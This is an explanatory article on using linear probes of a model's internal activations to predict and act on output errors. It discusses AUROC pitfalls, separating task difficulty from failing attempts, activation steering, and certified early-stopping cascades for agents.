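# Using a model's own internal error probes to steer or stop its output

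## How an internal error probe works and what its score can trigger

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images, video or the actions of a software agent. An error probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside such a network while it runs to estimate the chance that the output in progress will be wrong. Errors can include code that fails its tests, a picture without the dog the prompt asked for, or an online order for the wrong shoes.

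The probe produces its estimate before the output is complete, and in some designs before the first word is generated, so a system can still act on it. The system can stop the run, start again, keep the most promising of several attempts, or change the model's activations directly. How much this helps depends on more than the probe's accuracy, because predicting a failure doesn't guarantee that the system can prevent it.

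### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the list. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is usually written h. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, h holds 2,560 numbers and there are 36 layers, so a passage of 1,000 tokens yields 36,000 activations.

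No single number in h has an obvious meaning, but patterns across many of them can be meaningful. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding brain scans, where researchers train a classifier to tell from a scan what a person is looking at or thinking of. A scanner averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in each small cube of tissue, whereas researchers can read every value in an artificial network exactly.

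The probe's score also takes almost no extra compute, since the network computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that outperform language models used as monitors with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Google runs such probes in Gemini, though to catch misuse rather than errors.

### Building the probe

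An error probe is trained on a set of the model's attempts, each marked right or wrong. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and ran its first answer to each against the task's unit tests. Of these answers, 178 passed and 266 failed. For every task, Di Cicco saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Each layer therefore gives a table of 444 rows, each with 2,560 activation values and a pass/fail label.

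The usual classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(error | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting finds the w and b that give high probabilities to the attempts that failed and low ones to those that passed. Di Cicco's probe predicts passing instead, which only flips the sign. With 2,560 weights and 444 examples, some combination of weights will match the training labels by luck, so the fitting procedure also penalises large weights. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far h lies along it.

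Researchers differ on which token's activation to read. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used the last token of a tool call, the formatted request by which a language model operates other software. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used the last token of a worked solution to a maths problem. Middle to late layers tend to work best. Yeats and colleagues saw that pattern across most of the 18 models they ran, and Di Cicco's procedure most often picked layer 30 of 36. Anyone who tries many layers has to choose among them using the training data, because picking the layer with the best test score would inflate that score.

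The test must use tasks that were not in the probe's training data, which takes some care when the data include repeated attempts at the same task. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in a text game. A probe trained on six attempts at a task could have scored the other two by identifying the task, so they kept all attempts at a task on the same side of the train-test split.

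### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Most studies report a probe's quality as AUROC, or AUC for short, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Suppose a probe gives three failed attempts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three successful attempts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing every failure with every success gives nine pairs. The failure scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Interpreting AUROC as the chance of a correct ranking goes back to radiology, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) applied it to diseased and healthy patients.

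Di Cicco's probe reached a pooled AUROC (computed across different tasks) of 0.881 on unseen tasks. A rule that used only prompt length reached 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of every activation that prompt length could linearly explain. The pooled AUROC cannot show how the probe would rank two attempts at the same task (the within-task AUROC), because both would start from the same prompt and therefore the same activation.

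AUROC measures how well the scores rank attempts, but most actions need a threshold. In the example above, a rule that stops every attempt scoring over 0.5 ends two failures and one would-be success. Its success recall, the share of would-be successes that it lets finish, is two thirds. Raising the threshold to 0.65 still stops both failures but lets every success finish, without changing the AUROC.

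AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, which Yeats and colleagues count as an advantage when comparing models. But this can mislead anyone building a system that acts on the score, because the share of stops that are mistaken does depend on how common errors are. If half of 1,000 attempts fail, a rule that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes makes 400 correct stops and 50 mistaken ones. If only 50 fail, the same rule makes 40 correct stops and 95 mistaken ones.

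### Detectors that see only the output

Many error detectors don't need the model's activations. Some use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, some ask the model how confident it is, and some sample several answers and measure how much they agree (self-consistency). For images, a second model can inspect the picture. A probe has to outperform these methods to be worth using, because it needs access to activations, which users of a commercial model seldom have.

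In studies so far, internal probes have often detected errors better than methods that use only the model's visible output. Yuan and colleagues compared detectors on 200 unseen maths problems, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five answers, which requires generating all five, and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. Ruan and colleagues found that a scorer restricted to an agent's visible behaviour was barely better than chance in the first round. It became informative only around the third or fourth round, when over a third of the runs had already ended. Their probes did at least as well in the first round as the behavioural scorer did in any round.

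Some of the higher scores are suspect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe AUROCs of at least 0.997 on one question-answering benchmark, where self-consistency did no better than chance. But a crude statistic of first-layer attention reached 0.866 to 0.941 on the same benchmark, so its wrong answers probably differ from its right ones in shallow ways. The study's probes scored between 0.904 and 0.925 on a harder benchmark.

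Some errors also leave no signal for a probe to detect. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict a model's behavior from the prompt alone. The probes could often predict whether the model would decline a question or break a required format, but not whether it would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May attribute this failure to missing knowledge, because a model that lacks the fact has nothing inside it to compare its answer with. Di Cicco's result shows that this limit does not apply to every kind of task. Hard programming problems may produce an internal signal of difficulty that a misremembered fact does not.

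### Origins

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks and named them "probes". They compared probes to thermometers and made sure that the measurements never influenced the network. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used the idea to detect falsehoods in language models. They trained a classifier on true and false sentences about five topics and tested it on a sixth, with an average accuracy of 71% to 83% depending on the model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) went beyond measurement and shifted a language model's activations during generation to make its answers more truthful. The shifts followed chosen directions in a limited number of attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that move information between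 tokens.

### Three ways of producing an output

Most language models write one token at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the system draws one and appends it, and the process repeats on the longer text. Each token has its own activations, so a probe can produce a new score at each one. The system doesn't erase earlier tokens, so they can make a true ending hard to find. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest", which GPT-4 continued by incorrectly calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

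Diffusion models, which make most AI images, start from random noise and clean it up in steps. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. At each step, a network called the denoiser estimates the noise in the current picture, a scheduling rule removes part of it, and the result goes back into the denoiser. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 steps for the Stable Diffusion models and 20 for a newer model, PixArt-α. Until the last step, the picture is a compressed grid of numbers called the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Removing all the estimated noise at once halfway through and decoding the result gives a rough forecast of the final image. Video models denoise a whole clip in much the same way.

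The prompt enters the network through cross-attention. For each word and each place in the image, the network computes a value between 0 and 1, which *Grounded Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Refocusing* (2023) defines as the strength of association between the two. The values for one word form a cross-attention map of the image, and the map for "cat" has its highest values where a cat is taking shape. According to *D-Fusion* (2025), the maps locate objects poorly in the early steps and precisely in the middle ones, then shift to details such as the cat's face. If the picture ends up with no cat, the map for "cat" has no clear area of high values.

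Betti and colleagues give their error detector both these maps and the decoded forecast, which puts it on the border between a probe and a detector of decoded output. The forecast helps more than the maps. The detector caught 77% of the incomplete images with both inputs, 75% without the maps, and 62% without the forecast.

A few language models also work by denoising. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies models that start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over repeated passes. Its probe pools the activations from an attempt into a single vector.

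Agents add an outer loop in which a language model writes an action, an environment such as a web shop carries it out and returns feedback, and the model uses that feedback to write its next action. The runs in Ruan and colleagues' study lasted up to 20 rounds in the text game and up to 10 in a simulated shop, and each ended in success or failure. Their probes read the last token of each action. Predicting the outcome early can be useful here, because an agent that misreads the task in round one may spend every later round on the wrong goal.

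### From score to action

The surrounding system repeatedly records an activation, computes the probe's score, and decides whether to intervene or let the model continue. It often uses a gate, a rule that triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. To choose among finished candidate outputs, the system only needs to rank them by score.

Stopping, restarting and selecting only filter the model's attempts. Ruan and colleagues stop an agent's run if the score crosses a threshold at any of the first six rounds. Betti and colleagues restart an image from a new seed when their detector predicts that an object will be missing. Azaria and Mitchell proposed something similar for text, deleting a sentence that looks false and generating another. Selection, or best-of-N, lets N candidates finish and keeps the one with the lowest predicted error. In all these cases the probe doesn't change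 the model's computation, and it still reads the kind of activations it was fitted to. A poor probe can waste time or discard good attempts, but it cannot make worse an attempt that it lets through. Filtering yields a correct output only if the model sometimes produces one.

Interrupting, guiding and editing change what the model computes next. An interruption inserts text, such as a request to recheck the last step, and the model continues from there. Guidance is used mainly in image models and follows a gradient to move the latent toward a wanted property. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023) does this in the first 25 of 50 steps, using a hand-designed measure on the cross-attention maps instead of a trained probe. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) also adjusts the latent and stops at the same point, because objects settle into position early and later changes hardly move them.

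Editing, or activation steering, is the most direct response. Its simplest form, according to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adds a fixed direction to the hidden states during generation. The probe's own w is an obvious candidate for that direction. A gate can also control when editing happens. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests a scheme that steers the model toward answering "unknown" only on questions that its probe flags.

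Once a system alters the model's computation, a better probe score is no longer good evidence of a better output. Subtracting c·w from the activation h always lowers the predicted error, w·h + b, by c times the squared length of w, whatever the model then answers. Whether the answer improves depends on how later layers use the altered activation, and a probe fitted to unaltered activations gives no information about that. The output therefore needs a test that is independent of the probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* uses unit tests to grade the code that the steered model writes, with random directions as the comparison.

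Yuan and colleagues tested a single probe in several of these ways. On the 3-billion-parameter model, where the probe's AUROC was 0.953, they used its score to choose among samples, retried answers, and steered against its direction. None of these methods raised accuracy by more than three percentage points over the model's ordinary answers, and retrying every answer lowered it by three points.

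## Whether the probe detects a failing attempt or only a hard task

A high score from an error probe can mean that the current attempt is going wrong, or only that the model usually fails at this task. Detecting either one raises the pooled AUROC, but they call for different responses. Starting again should help if the attempt is worse than the model's usual attempt at the task, but if the model fails at the task nine times in ten, a fresh attempt will probably fail too.

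### Splitting the AUROC

AUROC is the share of failure–success pairs in which the failure has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Some pairs come from two attempts at the same task, and the rest from attempts at different tasks. Let w be the share of same-task pairs, A_within the AUROC over those pairs, and A_cross the AUROC over the rest. The overall share is then a weighted average:

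A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

A task with P failures and N successes has P × N same-task pairs. The weight w is the sum of these pairs over all tasks, divided by the total number of pairs (all failures times all successes). *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derived this formula for maths problems. A month later, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to software agents. When several models attempt the same tasks, the second paper counts a pair as same-task only if the same model made both attempts.

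They illustrate the problem with two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor has no access to the attempts and simply assigns each task its failure rate, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs:

- Each task supplies 9 same-task pairs, so w is 0.18. All 18 pairs are ties, so A_within is 0.5.
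- Of the other 82 pairs, 81 match a failure at the harder task with a success at the easier one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. It gets the last pair wrong, so A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988.
- The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

A score of 0.90 would look like good failure detection, yet this predictor cannot tell any attempt from another at the same task.

As the number of tasks grows, w shrinks, because cross-task pairs increase much faster than same-task pairs. In one collection of 5,000 attempts at 500 tasks, w is only 0.00068. If a probe went from random guessing to a perfect ranking within every task, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003, too little to notice. If researchers record one attempt per task, w is exactly zero and, as Bulut points out, they cannot tell from the pooled AUROC alone whether a probe detects anything about the attempt.

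Keeping the training and test tasks separate prevents a probe from memorising particular tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common, and so detect a hard task rather than a failing attempt.

### Repeated attempts by software agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections in which the same model had attempted the same task several times. The largest has 80,036 attempts by three Llama 3 models at 3,591 programming tasks, and 83% of the attempts failed. A second has 67,074 attempts by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, at 6,306 programming tasks, and a third has 6,834 attempts by 17 models at 134 tasks across ten domains. In each collection, only 22% to 28% of the model–task combinations include both a success and a failure, and only these contribute to the within-task AUROC.

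For comparison, they built a "difficulty oracle", which scores an attempt by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task. Their other predictors use visible features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions. On the Llama attempts, the results were:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate only (difficulty oracle) | 0.945 | 0.500 |
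| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The oracle has by far the best pooled score but cannot rank attempts at the same task. The run itself becomes informative slowly. Part of the rise in within-task AUROC could come from short runs dropping out of the later rows, so the researchers also followed 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose in these runs, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

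For Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. The lack of improvement in within-task AUROC may reflect the model's strength. Across the 17 models in the third collection, failures were harder to predict for more capable models, with a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a detector built on a weak agent may not work on a strong one.

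In the third collection, the same model's results on its other attempts at the task predicted the outcome of a run with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Features of the complete current run gave 0.726 on their own. Combining the two gave 0.923, so watching the run added 0.029.

The choice of checkpoint can also inflate results. Some evaluations score a run after a fixed fraction of its length, such as the first quarter. A live system cannot locate that point because it depends on the run's final length, which is itself related to failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published detector, Automata, and measured an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn covering a similar amount of the run. Final length alone scored 0.614.

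### Probes on the agents' activations

The activations might contain information that visible behaviour doesn't show. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). The runs include about ten attempts at each of 500 tasks by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The linear probes used the activation at the last token of turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40.

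Average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one configuration, on Qwen, remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with an AUROC of 0.551. A planted feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000, so the method could have found a strong signal. The activations contained plenty of other information, including almost everything about the length of the run so far and which code repository the task came from.

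A much simpler predictor, using three measures of length, had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at all four turns, but its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, which is about chance. So even a probe that performs well across tasks may only be measuring length, which is simpler to do directly.

With 142 usable Laguna tasks, the test could reliably detect only a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, so it could have missed a weak signal of 0.53. The researchers also excluded runs over 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, while the median run in the full collection has about 36,000. The result is good evidence against a strong early signal in these two models' shorter runs, but weaker evidence about longer ones.

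Silva and colleagues had reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 with probes on the same models' activations, but those probes predict whether the code passes its tests at the current step, not whether the run will eventually succeed. The test result can change with every edit. The study also didn't compare attempts at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that task difficulty may explain other early successes of activation probes. They contrast their result with that of Ruan and colleagues, whose probes predicted failure from an agent's first round. But they did not test the text game or the simulated shop from that study, so their explanation remains a conjecture in those settings.

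### Solutions to maths problems

Yuan and colleagues make the strongest case that a model's activations reveal errors in its own reasoning. They fitted their last-token probe to one worked solution for each of 100 maths problems. In cross-validation on those problems, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 for five of nine models and reached 0.977 for a 72-billion-parameter model. On new problems, its AUROC was highest for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 0.95, and between 0.72 and 0.85 for the other four models tested.

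They also found a signal early in the solution. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a probe on the first reasoning step scored 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840), while a classifier using the words of that step scored 0.590. They concluded that the model has information about its errors that does not appear in its text.

Task difficulty could produce the same gap. The word classifier used only the text of the first step, whereas the activation at the end of that step also contains information from the problem statement. With a single solution per problem, w is zero, and the comparison cannot distinguish a failing solution from a hard problem. A fairer baseline would include the problem statement.

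Bulut built such a baseline for two other small models, using each problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple counts of its text and which model was attempting it. The baseline predicted success on unseen problems with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the attempt, including some of the model's activations, raised this to 0.85, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was small, so a moderate gain remains possible.

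Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They generated five solutions to each of 50 problems, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions and could be used in the comparison.

| Model (parameters) | Effect size d | Average score of wrong solutions | Average score of right solutions | Problems with both |
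|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 18 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table. If the scores of individual solutions follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to a within-task AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 corresponds to about 0.54. A fifth model, trained to reason at length, had a d of −0.30 on 14 mixed problems. Its wrong solutions scored slightly lower than its right ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

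This control is evidence that, in three of the models, finished wrong solutions tend to score higher than finished right ones to the same problem. The signal is much weaker than one would expect from the 0.95, and the samples are small, since 18 problems with five solutions each supply at most 108 wrong-right pairs. The control also doesn't support the claim about early detection because, as Bulut notes, Yuan and colleagues applied it to probes on the full solution and not to the first-step probe. By the last token the model has written its answer, and the activation may reflect flaws that are already visible in the text.

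### What remains within a problem

To test early detection directly, Bulut rebuilt Joey David's 2025 probe, which uses the first few tokens of a reasoning model's output to predict success. The data came from a 7-billion-parameter model that attempted each of 128 maths problems 256 times. After four tokens, the rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-task AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed at chance at all ten checkpoints up to token 512.

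The pooled score also fell, to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut's explanation is that the early activations still contain information about the prompt, including how hard it is, and that this information fades as the model writes.

A probe fitted after subtracting each problem's average activation did a little better, with a within-task AUROC of 0.556 at token 32. Most of that signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, failed attempts were a quarter to a sixth as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The probe could detect that kind of error from the start, but not the more common failures on hard problems.

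*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a stronger within-task result. A probe on the first 48 tokens of an answer correctly ranked 74% of 73 held-out pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. A classifier using only the words of those 48 tokens ranked 75% correctly, so the probe was detecting information about the attempt, but that information was also available in the text. In the full set of 237 pairs, the probe did little better than chance except when the wrong answer committed to a conclusion sooner than the right one. It ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and 52% of the others.

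Probes may add more when they predict a choice the model is making. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activation probes with predictors based on the prompt. The activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by about three percentage points or less, which was within the noise. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make up an answer by 7.4 points. Whether the model refuses depends on its own computation, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

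### What output confidence already reveals

A probe might also duplicate information in the model's output probabilities, which are easier to obtain. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested this on single tokens. The target was the model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

In GPT-2, a small early language model, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514, but it fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activation. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%.

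The controlled correlation varied greatly between models. Among models with about 3 billion parameters, it was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.091 for Llama 3.2. Carmichael also compared two models from Pythia, a family trained on the same data with nearly the same recipe. The 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted text better than the 1-billion one, but its controlled correlation was only 0.106, compared with 0.246 for the smaller model. Both had correlations of about 0.3 early in training, and the larger one lost most of its signal later. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will keep working when the model changes.

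The remaining signal has some practical value. In question-answering tests, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the errors that a monitor based on output confidence missed.

The 60.3% figure applies to token-level loss, not to whole answers. In the maths experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the probability of the full solution had an AUROC of only 0.676, compared with 0.953 for the probe, so output confidence seems to account for less there. Controlling for confidence also doesn't control for difficulty, because a probe can identify hard tasks better than the output probabilities do and still fail to rank two attempts at the same task.

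### Kinds of failure, and where they begin

Even a probe that correctly identifies a failing attempt doesn't determine what to do about it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separated failures by whether the model could still have recovered. They sampled 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each wrong solution at many points and let the model continue from each point 8 or 16 times.

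The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates how recoverable the solution is at that point. The researchers treat a solution as lost from the first step after which this share never again exceeds 10%, which gives three types of failure:

- In a capability gap, the solution is lost before the model has written anything. These made up about 53% of the larger model's failures.
- In about 38%, the solution was recoverable at first and passed a point of no return partway through.
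- In a near miss, about 9% of failures, the model could still have reached the right answer at every point tested.

The system should switch to a stronger model for a capability gap, try again after a near miss, and back up or start over when a solution can no longer recover from its errors.

An ordinary correctness probe scored 0.81 on both models, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using features of the text. At a cutoff of 50% predicted correctness, the larger model's probe missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of solutions past a point of no return and 47% of near misses. Such high miss rates are compatible with accurate probabilities, because only about 17% of the solutions were wrong and a predicted chance of success below 50% was seldom justified. But the probe flagged near misses, the rarest type of failure, at the highest rate.

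The ranking of failure types also depended on how the researchers trained the probe. The ordinary probe assigned a higher predicted chance of success to solutions past a point of no return than to near misses 76% of the time. A probe that used the same activations but was trained partly on the recovery rates did so only 40% of the time. The two probes differed in several ways, so the change in labels may not be the only cause.

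Finding the step where a solution became unrecoverable was even harder. These steps usually come late, so the baseline for the probes was a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. On the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained for this task averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five of these probes improved the result by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, with no clear gain under another.

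The activations may still contain the location of the last good step. Subhnil and colleagues found that their software had often read activations from slightly too early in the text. For about half of the solutions, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. Their labels are also noisy because they are based on only a few continuations per point. Until someone repeats the test with better data, there is no evidence that a probe can find the last good step so that a system can back up to it.

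### Decisions that each signal supports

A prediction of task difficulty is enough for deciding how to handle each task, such as whether to send it to a stronger model, how much compute to give it, or whether to ask a person for help. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes on pre-generation activations to choose between models, and matched the performance of a high-capability model at 17% to 70% lower cost. A probe like Di Cicco's, which gives every attempt at a task the same score, suits this use, but it should have to outperform simpler predictors. On the 17-model collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826 using only each task's listed domain and difficulty tier.

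A probe needs a high within-task AUROC to guide decisions between attempts at the same task, such as whether to restart a run, which of several answers is best, or whether to pick a new seed for an image. These attempts share the same prompt, so its difficulty raises or lowers all their scores together and cannot help to choose among them. Weak within-task ranking may be one reason Yuan and colleagues gained so little from choosing among samples.

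Whether early stopping requires a probe that detects failing attempts, or only one that detects hard tasks, depends on how the system uses the saved compute. If the system moves on to another task, abandoning a hard one can help even when the probe has detected nothing wrong with the attempt. If it retries the same task, the probe must identify attempts that are worse than a new one would probably be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and solved more tasks by allocating tokens according to difficulty than by aborting runs that looked likely to fail.

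## Stopping an agent's run early

A failing agent can continue for many rounds, so stopping it early can save a lot of tokens. But stopping early can also cut off a run that would have succeeded, and this loss is easy to miss because the run never reaches its result. Ruan and colleagues developed a stopping rule that limits this loss. The user picks a target for success recall, such as 90%, and the rule is designed to save as many tokens as possible while meeting it.

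### The abort cascade

The rule places a gate after each of an agent's first six rounds. Each gate has its own threshold and its own probe, fitted to the runs still going at that round. A run must pass every gate it reaches. Ruan and colleagues call the series a cascade.

They set the thresholds on a group of calibration tasks. Suppose that 100 runs on these tasks succeeded, and that a candidate threshold would let 99 of them continue. The true pass rate could be lower than 99%, because 100 runs is a small sample. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the count into a cautious estimate. For k passes out of n, its lower bound is the pass rate p at which a result of k or more would occur only 5% of the time:

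P(at least k of n pass, given p) = 0.05

If 99 out of 100 successful runs pass at a given threshold, the bound on the pass rate is 95.3%. That is high enough for a gate required to pass 95% of successes, but not for one required to pass 98%. The gate uses the lowest qualifying threshold because it stops the most runs. If there are too few successes for any threshold to qualify, the gate stops nothing.

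A cascade can miss its target pass rate even if every gate meets its own. Two gates that each pass 98% of successes will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Six such gates could together pass between 88% and 98%. Requiring each gate to pass at least 98.3% would guarantee 90% overall, but this would be too strict because gates often stop the same runs and fewer successes reach the later gates.

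Ruan and colleagues instead search for a good combination of pass rates. Each gate's required rate can be 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% turns the gate off. Six options at six gates give 6^6 = 46,656 combinations, which the paper calls budget vectors. For each one, they set the thresholds on the calibration tasks and simulate the cascade on recorded runs from separate validation tasks. They keep the combination that saves the most tokens among those whose success recall on the validation tasks is at least two percentage points above the target. Calibration and validation each use 20% of the tasks, and the final test uses the other 60%.

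The two-point margin is there because some of the 46,656 combinations will do well on the validation tasks by luck. Ruan and colleagues measured the margin's effect by repeating the procedure on 20 random splits of one model's runs. The chosen cascade missed its target on 6 to 12 splits without the margin, depending on the target, and on at most four with it. The margin reduced savings by about one percentage point at a 90% target and about ten points at 95%.

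### Certifying a cascade

A margin makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule one out. A developer who needs a guarantee can freeze the chosen cascade and run it once on fresh data. Luck in the search can't affect the new runs, so a single Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of successes that pass all the gates is valid for the whole cascade. If the bound is below the target, the developer doesn't deploy the cascade.

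The best possible result is that all n successes in the fresh sample survive. If the true recall were ρ, this would happen with probability ρ^n. The lower bound is the value of ρ for which that probability is 5%:

ρ^n = 0.05, so ρ = 0.05^(1/n)

Certifying a target ρ* requires 0.05^(1/n) ≥ ρ*. Taking logarithms gives ln(0.05) ≥ n·ln(ρ*). Since ln(ρ*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

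n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(ρ*)

For a target of 98%, the right-hand side is 148.3, so the developer needs at least 149 successes. A target of 90% needs 29, 95% needs 59, and 99% needs 299. A better probe can't reduce these numbers, because they already assume that the cascade stops none of the successful runs in the sample. If it stops one, certifying 98% takes 236 successes. Only successful runs count, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would need about 1,000 attempts to supply 299 successes.

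The calculation assumes that the successes are independent, but several attempts at the same task are not. If something in a task triggers the gate, the gate may stop every successful attempt at that task. A sample of 149 successes from 20 tasks therefore provides less evidence about recall than 149 successes from different tasks, and the safest sample has one attempt per task.

### Savings in a game and a shop

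Ruan and colleagues tested the cascade with three small models in two environments. In TextCraft, a text game, the agent has to make an item by following recipes. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a request. They recorded 800 runs for each of the six pairings, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four attempts at each of 200 tasks in WebShop. For comparison, they used the same search to find the best single gate. The figures are percentages of all generated tokens, averaged over 20 splits:

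| Environment and model | Single gate, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall | Cascade, 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 |
| WebShop, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
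| WebShop, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |

Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every case. The savings varied more. For Qwen3 in WebShop at 95% recall, their standard deviation across splits was 15.8 percentage points, so a developer with one data set could save much more or much less than the average.

The cascade helps most when the probe needs a few rounds to become accurate. For Qwen3 in WebShop, the probe's AUROC was 0.591 after the first round and 0.896 after the third. Stopping earlier saves more tokens, but early gates make more mistakes. The search can let almost all runs through the early gates and make the later ones stricter. Requiring the same pass rate at every gate saved at most 8.3% in TextCraft and nothing in WebShop.

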